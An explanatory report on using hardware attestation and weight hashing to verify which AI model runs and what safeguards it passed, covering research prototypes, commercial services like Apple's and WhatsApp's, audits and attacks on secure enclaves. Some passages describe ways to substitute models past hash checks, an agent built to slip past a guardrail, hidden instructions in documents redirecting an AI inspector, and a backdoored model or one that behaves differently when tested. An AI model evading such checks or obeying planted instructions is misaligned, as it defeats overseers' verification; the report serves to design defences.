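If A changes a single weight, the hash of the block containing it changes, then the hash of the pair containing that block, and so on through all 20 rounds to the root. The new root looks unrelated to the old one. SHA-256 behaves this way on inputs of any size. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit, but their hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

The size of the change in the hash is therefore unrelated to the size of the change in behaviour. Slightly altering one weight in a trillion would almost certainly leave all the inspector's verdicts unchanged, while replacing the inspector with the twin could reverse the verdicts that matter. Either change would flip about half of the root's 256 bits.

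If B has the full list of block hashes, it can also see which blocks differ, but this is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed. Rounding all the weights to a slightly coarser format changes nearly every block and may hardly affect the answers, while a targeted edit to a few blocks could give the inspector a blind spot.

B can thus learn from a hash only whether the inspector is exactly the tested one. If A's engineers want to install a harmless improvement, B has to treat the result as an untested system, and the two sides have to test it again or agree on another reason to accept it.

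### Two models with the same hash

Although SHA-256 makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, Gloria Z warns that two different models can still share a hash if the rules for computing it are loose or the program computes it too early in the loading process.

Loose rules about what to measure might cover a list of weights but not how to arrange them. Suppose a file contains the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, which fill a table with two rows and two columns. One program fills the table row by row and another fills it column by column. If each program then multiplies each row by the input (1, 1) and sums the results, the first gets (3, 7) and the second gets (4, 6), even though both read the same file with the same hash.

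A large model rearranged like this would normally produce nonsense, and B would notice. Changes to scale factors are harder to notice. Compact number formats often store each weight as a small whole number and keep a separate scale factor for a whole group of weights. A stored 50 means 0.5 with a factor of 0.01, and 1 with a factor of 0.02. If the hash leaves out the factors, A can strengthen or weaken whole parts of the model without changing the hash.

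Computing the hash too early is probably more dangerous. Suppose the program hashes the approved weights as it reads them from disk, then converts them to a compact format and merges in an adapter. The attestation will then contain the approved hash whichever adapter A uses.

The rules therefore have to specify each table's name, shape, order, number format and scale factors, and the hash has to cover the adapter. Hashing the final contents of the GPUs' memory would also catch later changes, but those contents depend on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs, so the same inspector would have different hashes on different servers. Hashing the files is more practical, but the launch measurement must then cover the code that converts them, and B must review that code.

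### Weights that stay locked until the machine attests

A and B could encrypt the inspector's weights and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, instead of having B check evidence about weights that A already holds. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design of this type, which is meant to let an AI developer run its model on somebody else's computers without giving the model away.

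The owner encrypts the weights, so they can be kept in ordinary storage, and a key service holds the decryption key. Like B's engineers in the attestation round described earlier, the service checks the protected program's report. It then sends the key in a form that only this program can open, and the program decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

This prevents theft better than it identifies a model. The measured program is a general loader without weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same program may serve many different models. A could pass attestation with the approved loader, receive the inspector's key, and then give the loader a different file with a different key. To stop this, the loader could report the hash of what it decrypted, or refuse any file not encrypted and authenticated with the key from the joint service. A never sees that key, so it could not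 prepare a substitute file that the loader would accept.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the decryption key. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. A machine that the owner runs avoids this, but the owner has to build it securely. A key service inside the protected environment never exposes the key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read guidance from the think tank RAND as effectively requiring this for models that capable states might try to steal. Between A and B, the choice is also political. If A held the key, it could study the inspector at leisure for blind spots, and if B held it, B could refuse to release it and so keep the inspector from starting. They could split the key so that both have to agree to its use.

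When engineers replace a version of the loader because it has a security hole, the release rules must also change so that the service stops accepting the old version. Otherwise, A could start the old loader, pass attestation with accurate measurements, and use the hole to take the weights.

It also matters which software receives the key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many cloud systems an administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. The paper's system therefore measures both the virtual machine and the AI application, and gives the key only to the application. It also disables the operating system's functions for copying out memory.

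In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing the keys to encrypted model weights. A model's builder signs the conditions under which the weights may be decrypted. A key broker releases the key only to a machine whose processor passes attestation, as must its GPUs if the conditions require it.

The public demonstration tests less than this. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the demonstration runs as a single ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. They can show that the protocol's logic works as written. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but outsiders have only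 the company's account of this.

### The cost in speed

If all this protection made the inspector ten times slower, A and B might reasonably leave it out. The most detailed measurements are by Asad and Grunseid, whose company, Confidential.ai, develops confidential-computing systems. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX. In each comparison, they kept the same disks and GPUs and changed only whether the protection was on.

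| Workload | Model | GPUs | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | under 1% in most tests at varying load |
| Answering, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Training | In-house models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 8 | 10–13% |

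The GPUs calculate about as fast with the protection on as without it. The delays come from communication. Each command that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and one model needed around 185 commands for each step of its answer. This adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured 2.28, to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while each piece of output travels back to the processor. A patch that moves this transfer into the background cut the time per token (a word or part of a word) from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. Patches cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

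Other researchers found larger losses. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27% on a B300 for most answering workloads. In one test, changing a single setting reduced the loss from 21% to 9%. Schambach and colleagues found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 63% of its speed on an H200 with one request at a time and 35% with 64. These results suggest that software and workload affect the loss more than the hardware's protection itself does, though nobody has run all these configurations on the same machine. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time for attestation and start-up and did not test whether the protection is secure.

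An inspector reads a great deal and answers with one of two messages. Most of the encrypted traffic between GPUs that slows a model down occurs while it reads its input, so the slowdown is proportionally smaller when the answer is long. With an input of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 slowed by 14.4% when it wrote 256 tokens and by 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. The slowdown also depends on how engineers divide the model among the GPUs. With 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, MiniMax-M2.7 slowed by 14.5% in a layout that split part of each calculation across GPUs, while the larger Qwen3.5-397B slowed by 1.9% in a layout that avoided this. A and B can probably expect a slowdown of up to about 15% if the inspector answers at once, and less if it reasons at length first.

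## Prototypes that bind test results and safeguards to a model

B learns from a matching hash that A has loaded the weights the two sides tested. B may also want evidence of the score those weights got, or that a filter examined a message before it left the machine. *Property attestation* can supply both. The hardware signs a statement about a computation, without the model's owner having to reveal the weights. This use of attestation comes closest to certifying what an AI system does. Several research groups have built prototypes since 2024.

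### A public program with a secret input

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the general scheme. A program f takes a public input x and a secret input s, and returns a result r:

r = f(x, s)

In a test of the inspector, x is the file of test cases, s is the weights and r is the score. The program f, whose source code is public, runs the model on the test cases and scores its answers. The protected machine measures f as f loads. When f finishes, it computes Hash(x, r), and the hardware signs a report that contains this hash and the measurement of f. B has f, x and r, so it can compute both values and check them against the signed report. If both values match and the signature is valid, B can conclude that f ran on x and returned r.

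In this basic form, B learns only that some secret input s made f return a high score. A could have supplied a different model that does well on tests. To fix this, f hashes the weights and includes the hash in r with the score. B can then compare that hash with the one it gets from the machine in service. The weights stay secret because nobody can recover them from the hash.

### Certifying a score

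*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) was the first framework of this kind for machine learning. It ran in Intel's SGX enclaves, without a GPU, and its largest model had only 14.7 million weights. It could certify the make-up of a training set, the data and settings that produced a model, a model's accuracy on a test, and that a given output came from a given model and input.

Certifying accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time. The relative overhead was much larger for single predictions, because the smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to make one and the hardware took 29 milliseconds to sign the report. To reduce this, the researchers had the enclave create its own signing key, which the hardware certifies once. Signing each prediction with that key cut the added time to 0.9 milliseconds.

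Duddu and colleagues also write that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's record. A report can confirm that the developer ran a program for differential privacy, but the program may still have a bug. Laminator relies on signed certificates from outside bodies for the quality of the data.

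In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Their protocol has three steps.

1. If the model is too big for the protected machine, the machine rounds its weights to a more compact format. It signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the rounded version.
2. The model's owner and the auditor each check the machine's report, then send it their encrypted files. The machine runs the auditor's test on the owner's model. It publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
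3. When the model goes into service, another protected machine fetches that statement, hashes the weights it has received and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer then comes with a report that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

The third step is what B needs, because it connects the model that passed the test to the one that is running.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where it had no GPU. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks and compared the results with those from the same model on an ordinary GPU.

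| | Rounded model in the enclave | Full-precision model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU. By its own prices, 21.7 is the ratio for the same kind of processor without an enclave ($2.61), and the ratio with an enclave is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave only roughly doubles the cost.

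The accuracy figures are a bigger concern for A and B. Schnabl and colleagues would let an owner test the rounded model, deploy the original, and treat the score as an approximation. But the two versions' accuracy differs by 7.5 percentage points here, partly because of rounding and partly because the enclave version could take in less text at once. A and B would do better to test the exact version they intend to run.

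Scores also vary by chance. The rounded model got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on the knowledge questions in three set-ups, and the researchers attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. If A could repeat the test in private and show B only the best result, the certificate would be genuine but the score would overstate the model's ability. The machine in this protocol publishes a report when it starts and another when it finishes, so B could look for tests that started but never produced a score. The two sides could also agree beforehand on how many runs count.

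### Larger models and larger datasets

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) removed the main bottleneck by pairing a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100. The table gives its times for Llama-3.1-8B. Both columns include the overhead of confidential computing, so the difference between them is the time the certificate adds.

| Task | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
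|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, questions in memory | 7.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| Knowledge test, questions on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Further training, data on disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Rounding the weights | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| Answering one prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Answering a session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

The single prompt takes three times as long because the program first hashes all 15 gigabytes of the model. The inspector should therefore hash its weights once at startup rather than for each verdict.

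When data is on a disk, the program has to hash each record as it reads it, as with the weights, or A could change the data between two readings. But training programs fetch records in random order, and the result of an ordinary chain of hashes depends on the order. In the toy extend rule used earlier for measured boot, the hashes 12, 45 and 30 gave 24 in one order and 97 in another. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead. In a toy version that keeps the remainder after division by 101, 12 × 45 × 30 leaves 40 in any order, and changing the 30 to 31 leaves 75. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime in place of 101. It also attaches each record's position in the file before hashing, so A cannot answer a request for record 7 with record 9.

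PAL\*M can also certify that one model came from another by a stated method. If A's engineers wanted to install a harmless improvement, a certificate could show that the new weights came from training the tested inspector further on a particular dataset. B could then read the dataset, but would still have to judge whether training on it could have created a blind spot, so the certificate would narrow the new round of testing but not replace it.

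The researchers used a proof tool called Tamarin to check that an attacker who controls the host computer and the network cannot forge or replay a report. The proof assumes the hardware is sound and treats the processor and GPU as a single protected unit. Like AMD's SEV-SNP, the design does not address physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU.

### Keeping the test secret

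A developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it, either deliberately or because the questions leaked into the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models researchers examined. An outside tester who uses a company's online service also reveals the questions to the company. In the paper's design, the two sides send the weights and the questions over separate encrypted connections to the same protected machine, so neither sees the other's file.

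This approach has been tried outside the laboratory. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes an early pilot by the privacy-software group OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The 2024 trial with those partners used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

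If B writes the test cases and keeps them secret from A, A's engineers cannot prepare the inspector for them. But A also has to rely on the inspector, and A would know only the hash of B's cases, so it could not tell whether they were realistic or whether B had marked them fairly. Each state could instead write half of the cases and receive a separate score for its own half. Each would then have a result on a test whose quality it could judge, and they could reveal the old cases to each other after replacing them.

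### Certifying that a safeguard ran

The same scheme can certify a safeguard, which is what Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail to do. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. A company may claim to run one but leave it out to save money. In Proof-of-Guardrail, f is an open-source program that contains the guardrail, and the secret input s is the company's AI agent. The user gets proof that the answer passed through the guardrail, without the company having to reveal how its agent works.

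The researchers put an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behind this system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and simulated three kinds of tampering. The verifier detected changed guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, a changed byte in the report in 100 of 100, and a changed answer in 100 of 100. Hashes and signatures should catch all of these, so the trials mainly show that the implementation works. The researchers did not test attacks on the hardware or attempts by the agent to take over the program around it.

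Running in the enclave made guardrail checks and answers take 25 to 38% longer. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and a user could verify it in about 5 milliseconds. The cloud machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for a small ordinary machine.

Jin and colleagues also measured how well the guardrails worked. On a set of real conversations, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content (a recall of 0.54), and about four in ten of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.59). The unsafe content it missed would pass through with a valid certificate that the guardrail had run. The researchers warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and design an agent to get past it.

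Two details of the prototype weaken even the proof of execution. First, the program called the filter through an outside company's service, so the filter's weights were not in the enclave. The measurement covered the code that made the call, and the user had to trust the company to run the right filter. Second, in the version for the messaging service Telegram, the signed hash covered the answer but not the question. If the inspector worked that way, A could present a certified "no violation" about one laboratory as the verdict on another.

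*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) compares safeguards of different kinds. KNOX is a protected environment in which regulators can observe AI agents that use tools such as e-mail. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planning model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. A monitor then compares each action with the list and blocks any that does not match. A second language model judges whether each disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law. The monitor records every action and decision in a hash chain, and the hardware signs the end of the chain.

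| What KNOX checks | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | Exact comparison with the list | 100% | 100% |
| Requests to the operating system | Exact comparison with the list | 100% | 100% |
| Time limits and stop signals | Fixed rule | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law | Judgement of a language model | 82–100% | 90–96% |

The ranges in the last row cover three different agents. Together, the checks, records and signatures added less than 1% to the running time. The result in the second row applies only to requests that the monitor can see. A hijacked tool can also make requests from the inside, and the monitor alone stopped 48% of these violations. Filters in the operating system stopped the rest, but the hardware's report does not directly show that anyone installed those filters.

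A monitor like this would help the inspector, since laboratory documents could contain hidden instructions meant to redirect the inspector. KNOX would stop the inspector from following an instruction to e-mail the records, but not an instruction to reply "no violation", because that is one of the two messages the inspector may send.

A log of an agent's actions is also only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, binds a recorded outcome to a model by putting a hash of the outcome and a fresh challenge into a signed report from a Trusted Platform Module, with a measurement of the model in one of the module's registers. A matching report gets the verdict "Attested", a changed model measurement gives "Contested", and a replayed report gives "Expired". All three cases produced the intended verdict, and the checker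 rejected a forged outcome. The experiment used a software emulator in place of the security chip and a made-up value in place of the model's hash. Sokolov states that it shows feasibility and gives no hardware-rooted guarantee.

### The certificate for the shared inspector

Suppose states A and B have tested the inspector on 1,000 cases. With the methods above, both could receive the following certificate. The text in bold depends on the hardware, and the text in italics depends on the quality of the test.

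> **In answer to challenge N, certified processors loaded the weights with hash W and ran program P on the case file with hash T. P returned 972 out of 1,000.** *The cases in T are like the violations that laboratories would really commit. P marks the answers correctly. The inspector will do as well at work as it did on T.* **Chip K loaded the same weights at its last start.**

The bold words still depend on the premises listed earlier for a valid report, including the manufacturer's honesty. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the whole procedure on several makers' hardware, so that each party, here A and B, can choose which maker's certificate to believe. This makes secrecy weaker, because a flaw in any one of the machines could expose the weights and the test.

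No choice of hardware helps with the words in italics. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases are innocent and 100 contain violations. An inspector that always answers "no violation" would score 900. One that clears every innocent case and catches 72 of the violations would score 972, the number on the certificate, but miss the other 28 violations. A and B can fix this particular fault by having P report missed violations and false alarms separately.

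Other faults are harder to detect from test scores. If someone trained the inspector before the joint test to overlook three specific laboratories, and none of the test cases resembles those laboratories' records, it will score as well as an inspector without that training. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test might also score as well.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes attaching a signed statement to each output. These statements could certify the inspector's verdicts while it is in use, and a hash tree lets B check them without seeing A's records. B gets its own part of the data and only a hash for A's part, which together are enough to recompute the signed root. If human inspectors come later, they can ask A for the records and compare them with that hash.

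The rule that each copy may send only two approved messages is the easiest part to certify. A few lines of code can check every outgoing message against those two, and engineers from both sides can read the code and agree that it is correct. If the report covers that code and data has no other way out of the machine, A has good reason to believe that its secrets are not leaving in the text of a message.

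## Deployed services, outside audits and security tests

The inspector's certificate is hypothetical, but ordinary phones already check attestation reports from AI services. Apple, Meta and Google run such services for tasks too demanding for a phone, and smaller companies sell private access to openly available models. They all use attestation mainly to persuade users that the operator's staff cannot read their data, rather than to show which model is running. Outsiders have looked for faults in these services, but not in the research prototypes.

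### What users can check

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that it can be read only by servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log. Apple can add releases to the log but cannot remove one without detection. It publishes each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, with tools for running the software on a Mac.

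The log matters because Apple signs its own software. Without it, Apple could sign a version that copies requests and use it on a single journalist, whose phone would accept the valid signature. With the log, the phone rejects that version unless Apple has listed it publicly. Researchers can then analyze it, though a release can be in use for up to three months before they see it.

Apple protects the model files on its servers against alteration in the same way as the code. But its promise to publish measurements covers code, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) had to study the model through its answers in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They found the same model in every experiment from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new one in January.

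The researchers also found that Apple's published source code does not reliably show how the running service behaves. Apple releases only part of the source, and researchers cannot rebuild the programs from it to compare them with the ones Apple runs. In the source, the server checks the signature on a token that shows the user may use the service. But the live service accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, and it accepted a "one-time" token several times. An attacker would still need a valid token of another kind, so this did not open the service to everyone.

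In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on servers that combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For any component that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) explains that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not be enough to defeat the check. However, users must depend on the firmware and supply chains of more companies, as Husain and Nguyen point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026). Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

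WhatsApp's Private Processing runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), the app checks the nonce, the signature chain and the firmware version before it sends any messages. It also checks that the software appears in a log maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. This log is not a hash tree, so the public has to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

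Of the three large companies, Meta comes closest to attesting the weights. It logs a hash of each model and each system prompt, and the protected machine verifies both when it loads them. NCC Group (2025), a consultancy that reviewed the service for Meta, also lists prompt hashes among the log's contents. Meta keeps the weights and prompts private, so an outsider could learn that Meta had changed the model but could not test the new weights to find out what the change did.

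Attestation also does not stop data from leaving by a route the designers built. To search the web, the assistant writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers. Users can see each query and turn web search off.

Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models. According to its technical brief, Google relies on an outside auditor's validation of the design for the first release and plans to add further transparency and attestation later. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed parts of the system, including how it matches programs to a transparency log. This review provides evidence about the programs but not about Gemini's weights.

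Venice is a smaller company that sells access to many models. In its encrypted service, the customer's software encrypts prompts to a key contained in an Intel TDX report, and a protected gateway operated by Phala forwards them to a GPU server. Bednar, who developed a program for using the service, verified this chain as far as the GPU server in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. The measured claims cover neither the weights nor the software that runs the model, so a customer who paid for a large model could get a smaller, cheaper one with no change in the attestation.

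| Service | What a user can check | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | The server runs a release in the public log | Protected against alteration, but closed to outsiders |
| Meta | Genuine AMD hardware, recent firmware, logged software | Hash in the log, weights private |
| Google | An auditor's judgement of the design, for the first release | Outside the matching of programs that NCC Group reviewed |
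| Venice | A genuine Intel machine holds the encryption key | Not measured |

### A logged program that keeps the data

Husain and Nguyen tested what a logged program could do with a user's data by imitating an Apple feature. The feature sends raw photographs to Private Cloud Compute to certify that a real camera took them. The researchers wrote two server programs that process a photograph and return it. One also computes and keeps a gradient, the adjustments that training on the photograph would make to a model's weights. They listed both programs in their test log.

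The client accepted both servers, which returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. The gradient took up only about 48 kilobytes, but the researchers used it to rebuild the 64-by-64-pixel image the model had received, with almost no error.

In a basic layer of a model, each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant term. The gradient for each weight is its input times a number that the whole unit shares, and the gradient for the constant term is the shared number itself. If three pixels have the values 3, 5 and 2 and the shared number is 0.1, the four gradients are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Anyone who has all four can divide the first three by 0.1 to get the pixels back.

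The test ran on an imitation of Apple's system, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on these photographs. They also assumed that the harmful program was already in the log. With Apple's real log, researchers could download that program and might find the code that keeps the gradient if they examined it. For the shared inspector, engineers from both states would have to examine its program before either state accepted the program's measurement.

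### Settings outside the measurement

The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's service before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), records 12 weeks of work and 28 issues, eight of high severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that several of the issues would have let a phone accept a valid attestation report from an unsafe machine.

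The machine's measurement omitted some data that affected its behaviour. The software read a file of settings after the hardware had taken the measurement, and a malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to load extra code. The host also supplied unmeasured tables describing the machine's devices, and it could have used false tables to invent a device and give it access to protected memory. In both cases the phone would have received a genuine signature over the approved measurement. Meta now restricts the settings to safe values, and its start-up code checks the tables.

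The app also checked the age of AMD's firmware incorrectly. It took the version number from the report, but old firmware under an attacker's control could put a false number there. AMD's certificate for the chip's key also contains the version, and the firmware cannot change the certificate, so the app now checks the version there.

The most basic fault was that Meta had left a nonce out of the reports. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once and stole its keys could have presented the same report from a fake server indefinitely.

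Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly resolved four. It deliberately left eight minor ones unresolved and gave its reasons in the published audit. Trail of Bits considers the issues gaps in implementation, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other services to repeat them.

Bednar's check of Venice supports that expectation. The gateway builds its code as it starts, instead of running a fixed program whose contents the hardware measures. Someone may be able to add a key for remote login, and the report does not show whether one is present. The gateway records whether the next machine passed attestation, but a failure does not necessarily stop the request. Bednar also cites Andrew Miller's public dashboard, which tests about twenty such providers every day, and a separate report by Miller that found similar limits at Venice. Still, Bednar judges that the attestation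 gives customers much more evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep their prompts.

### Physical access and redirected connections

Audits of this kind assume that the chip's own protection works, and other researchers have tested that assumption. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in October 2025 academics demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract its attestation keys. A verifier could then accept a report from a machine with no protection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises a formal analysis led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The analysis found that an attacker who controls a compromised machine and can redirect a connection to it can receive data meant for a legitimate server, while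 the verifier mistakes the compromised machine for that server.

TEE.fail undermines the assumption that the chip's private key has stayed inside the chip. It also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, because their protection depends on the processor they work with. The redirection finding concerns a different step, the inference from "this software is running" to "it is running on the server I meant to reach". SC Media names WhatsApp's service among those affected by redirection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that redirection is a threat only if the connection ends at a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. On that view, both problems depend on who has custody of the machines.

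Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail but said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models, the sets of attacks their products are designed to resist. Gu and colleagues likewise put sophisticated physical attacks on NVIDIA's GPUs out of scope. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft standard from the American research organisation MITRE, makes physical tampering the cloud provider's responsibility.

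In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects this reply, arguing that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The industry's own definitions lend his objection some support. Meta's paper, citing an industry consortium, includes "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the people a TEE should keep out. The paper then relies on physical security at Meta's data centres to keep such people away.

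How much the exclusion matters depends on who owns the building. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can reasonably assume that the company has little to gain and much to lose from attacking its own machines. The assumption is much weaker if the verifier distrusts the owner, as when an inspector checks machines owned by a rival state.

Some attacks don't require physical access. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) warned of flaws in Intel's TDX firmware that could let someone in control of the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. An essay on the blog Unmitigated Risk describes a 2026 result in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a protected Intel virtual machine without breaking its encryption. According to the essay, many such failures arose because Intel designed SGX to protect films and similar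 content on single-user home computers, but cloud companies then used it on shared servers, where an attacker can run programs on the same processor as the victim.

### Recovering from a failure

Firmware flaws are the easiest to repair. Google had already upgraded its servers when it published the August bulletin. The verifier also has to raise the minimum firmware version it accepts, or an attacker could keep a machine on the old firmware. AMD's chips make this easier to enforce, because an upgrade also changes the signing key and the old firmware cannot produce the new key.

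WhatsApp's minimum firmware versions are built into the app, so a phone with an old copy of the app may keep accepting old firmware. Meta can withdraw faulty server software more quickly. It publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a dishonest host could hide a new revocation for a day at most. Approval of the basic virtual machine also expires after some weeks, even if nobody has found a fault.

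A stolen key is harder to deal with because somebody has to discover the theft before the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate. After that, verifiers that check for revocation will reject the chip's reports. Suppose an attacker extracts a key in March and the manufacturer revokes it in October. A genuine report from June and a forged one would both have valid signatures, so the verifier would have to discard everything signed with the key in those seven months, including the inspector's verdicts, unless other evidence supported it.

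Revocation also works poorly when a whole family of chips shares a weakness, because the manufacturer would have to reject every customer's machines at once. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 vulnerable SGX machines still counted as trusted months after researchers published the flaws. In March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key from one line of Intel processors. That key is fixed in the hardware, so no update can replace it, and a verifier who needs the protection has to stop accepting those chips.

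New firmware does not stop someone from opening a server, so recovery from physical attacks depends more on custody and tamper evidence. Apple goes further than Intel and AMD in guarding against these attacks, since its threat model includes skilled attackers with physical access. For the servers it builds itself, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each machine and activates a tamper switch. Its staff inspect the machines again on arrival while an outside observer watches, and only then issue the certificates that users' devices require. Apple also sends requests through an outside relay that hides the sender's address, so someone who broke into a single server would find it hard to steer a particular person's requests there.

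Meta had to add controls on which processors its service trusts after Trail of Bits pointed out that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. It now publishes the identities of authorised machines in an outside log. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation prove that a machine belongs to it, in addition to the manufacturer's proof that the chip is genuine. A client could then refuse a connection that had been redirected to an attacker's own machine. But the client has to trust the organisation to guard its machines, and a major reason for using a TEE is to keep that organisation from reading the data.

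Engineers are also changing the protocols and the hardware. SC Media reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is including formal verification in its standards for attested connections. Google Cloud uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which have encrypted links, for Apple's new servers. Meta's service uses H100s and relies on the speed of their links and the lack of commercial tapping equipment to protect data on the unencrypted links. However, encrypted links would not help a verifier who had accepted a forged report from the processor.

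### What a commercial customer can rely on

Suppose a law firm wants an AI service to summarise confidential documents. If the service has complete measurements, a public log and an outside audit, the firm has good reason to believe that the provider's staff cannot simply log in and read the documents, and some assurance that the provider has not secretly switched to software that copies them. With an ordinary service, the firm would have only a contract. The WhatsApp audit strengthens the case for attestation, because Meta could repair the serious faults without abandoning the design.

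The firm must also run the checks itself or use software that does. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents named validating attestation as their top challenge. Some of the risk is also in the application. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the application's developer responsible for logging and data retention, so the firm should find out what the approved program stores.

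Customers have much less evidence of which model is answering. Of the four services, only Meta's is known to log a hash of its model's weights, and WhatsApp users cannot test the model that the hash identifies. A firm that supplies its own weights or uses an open model could ask the service to include the hash in every attestation report, as the research prototypes do.

The firm depends on the provider and the data centre's owner for protection against physical attacks, which is probably acceptable for most commercial documents. An update can restore confidence in later reports, but it cannot recover documents that someone has already copied, so the firm might keep its most sensitive cases on its own computers. Bednar estimates that two small machines able to run a fairly large model cost about $10,000, or $460 to $480 a month over two years including electricity.

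## Behaviour of models whose weights are already known

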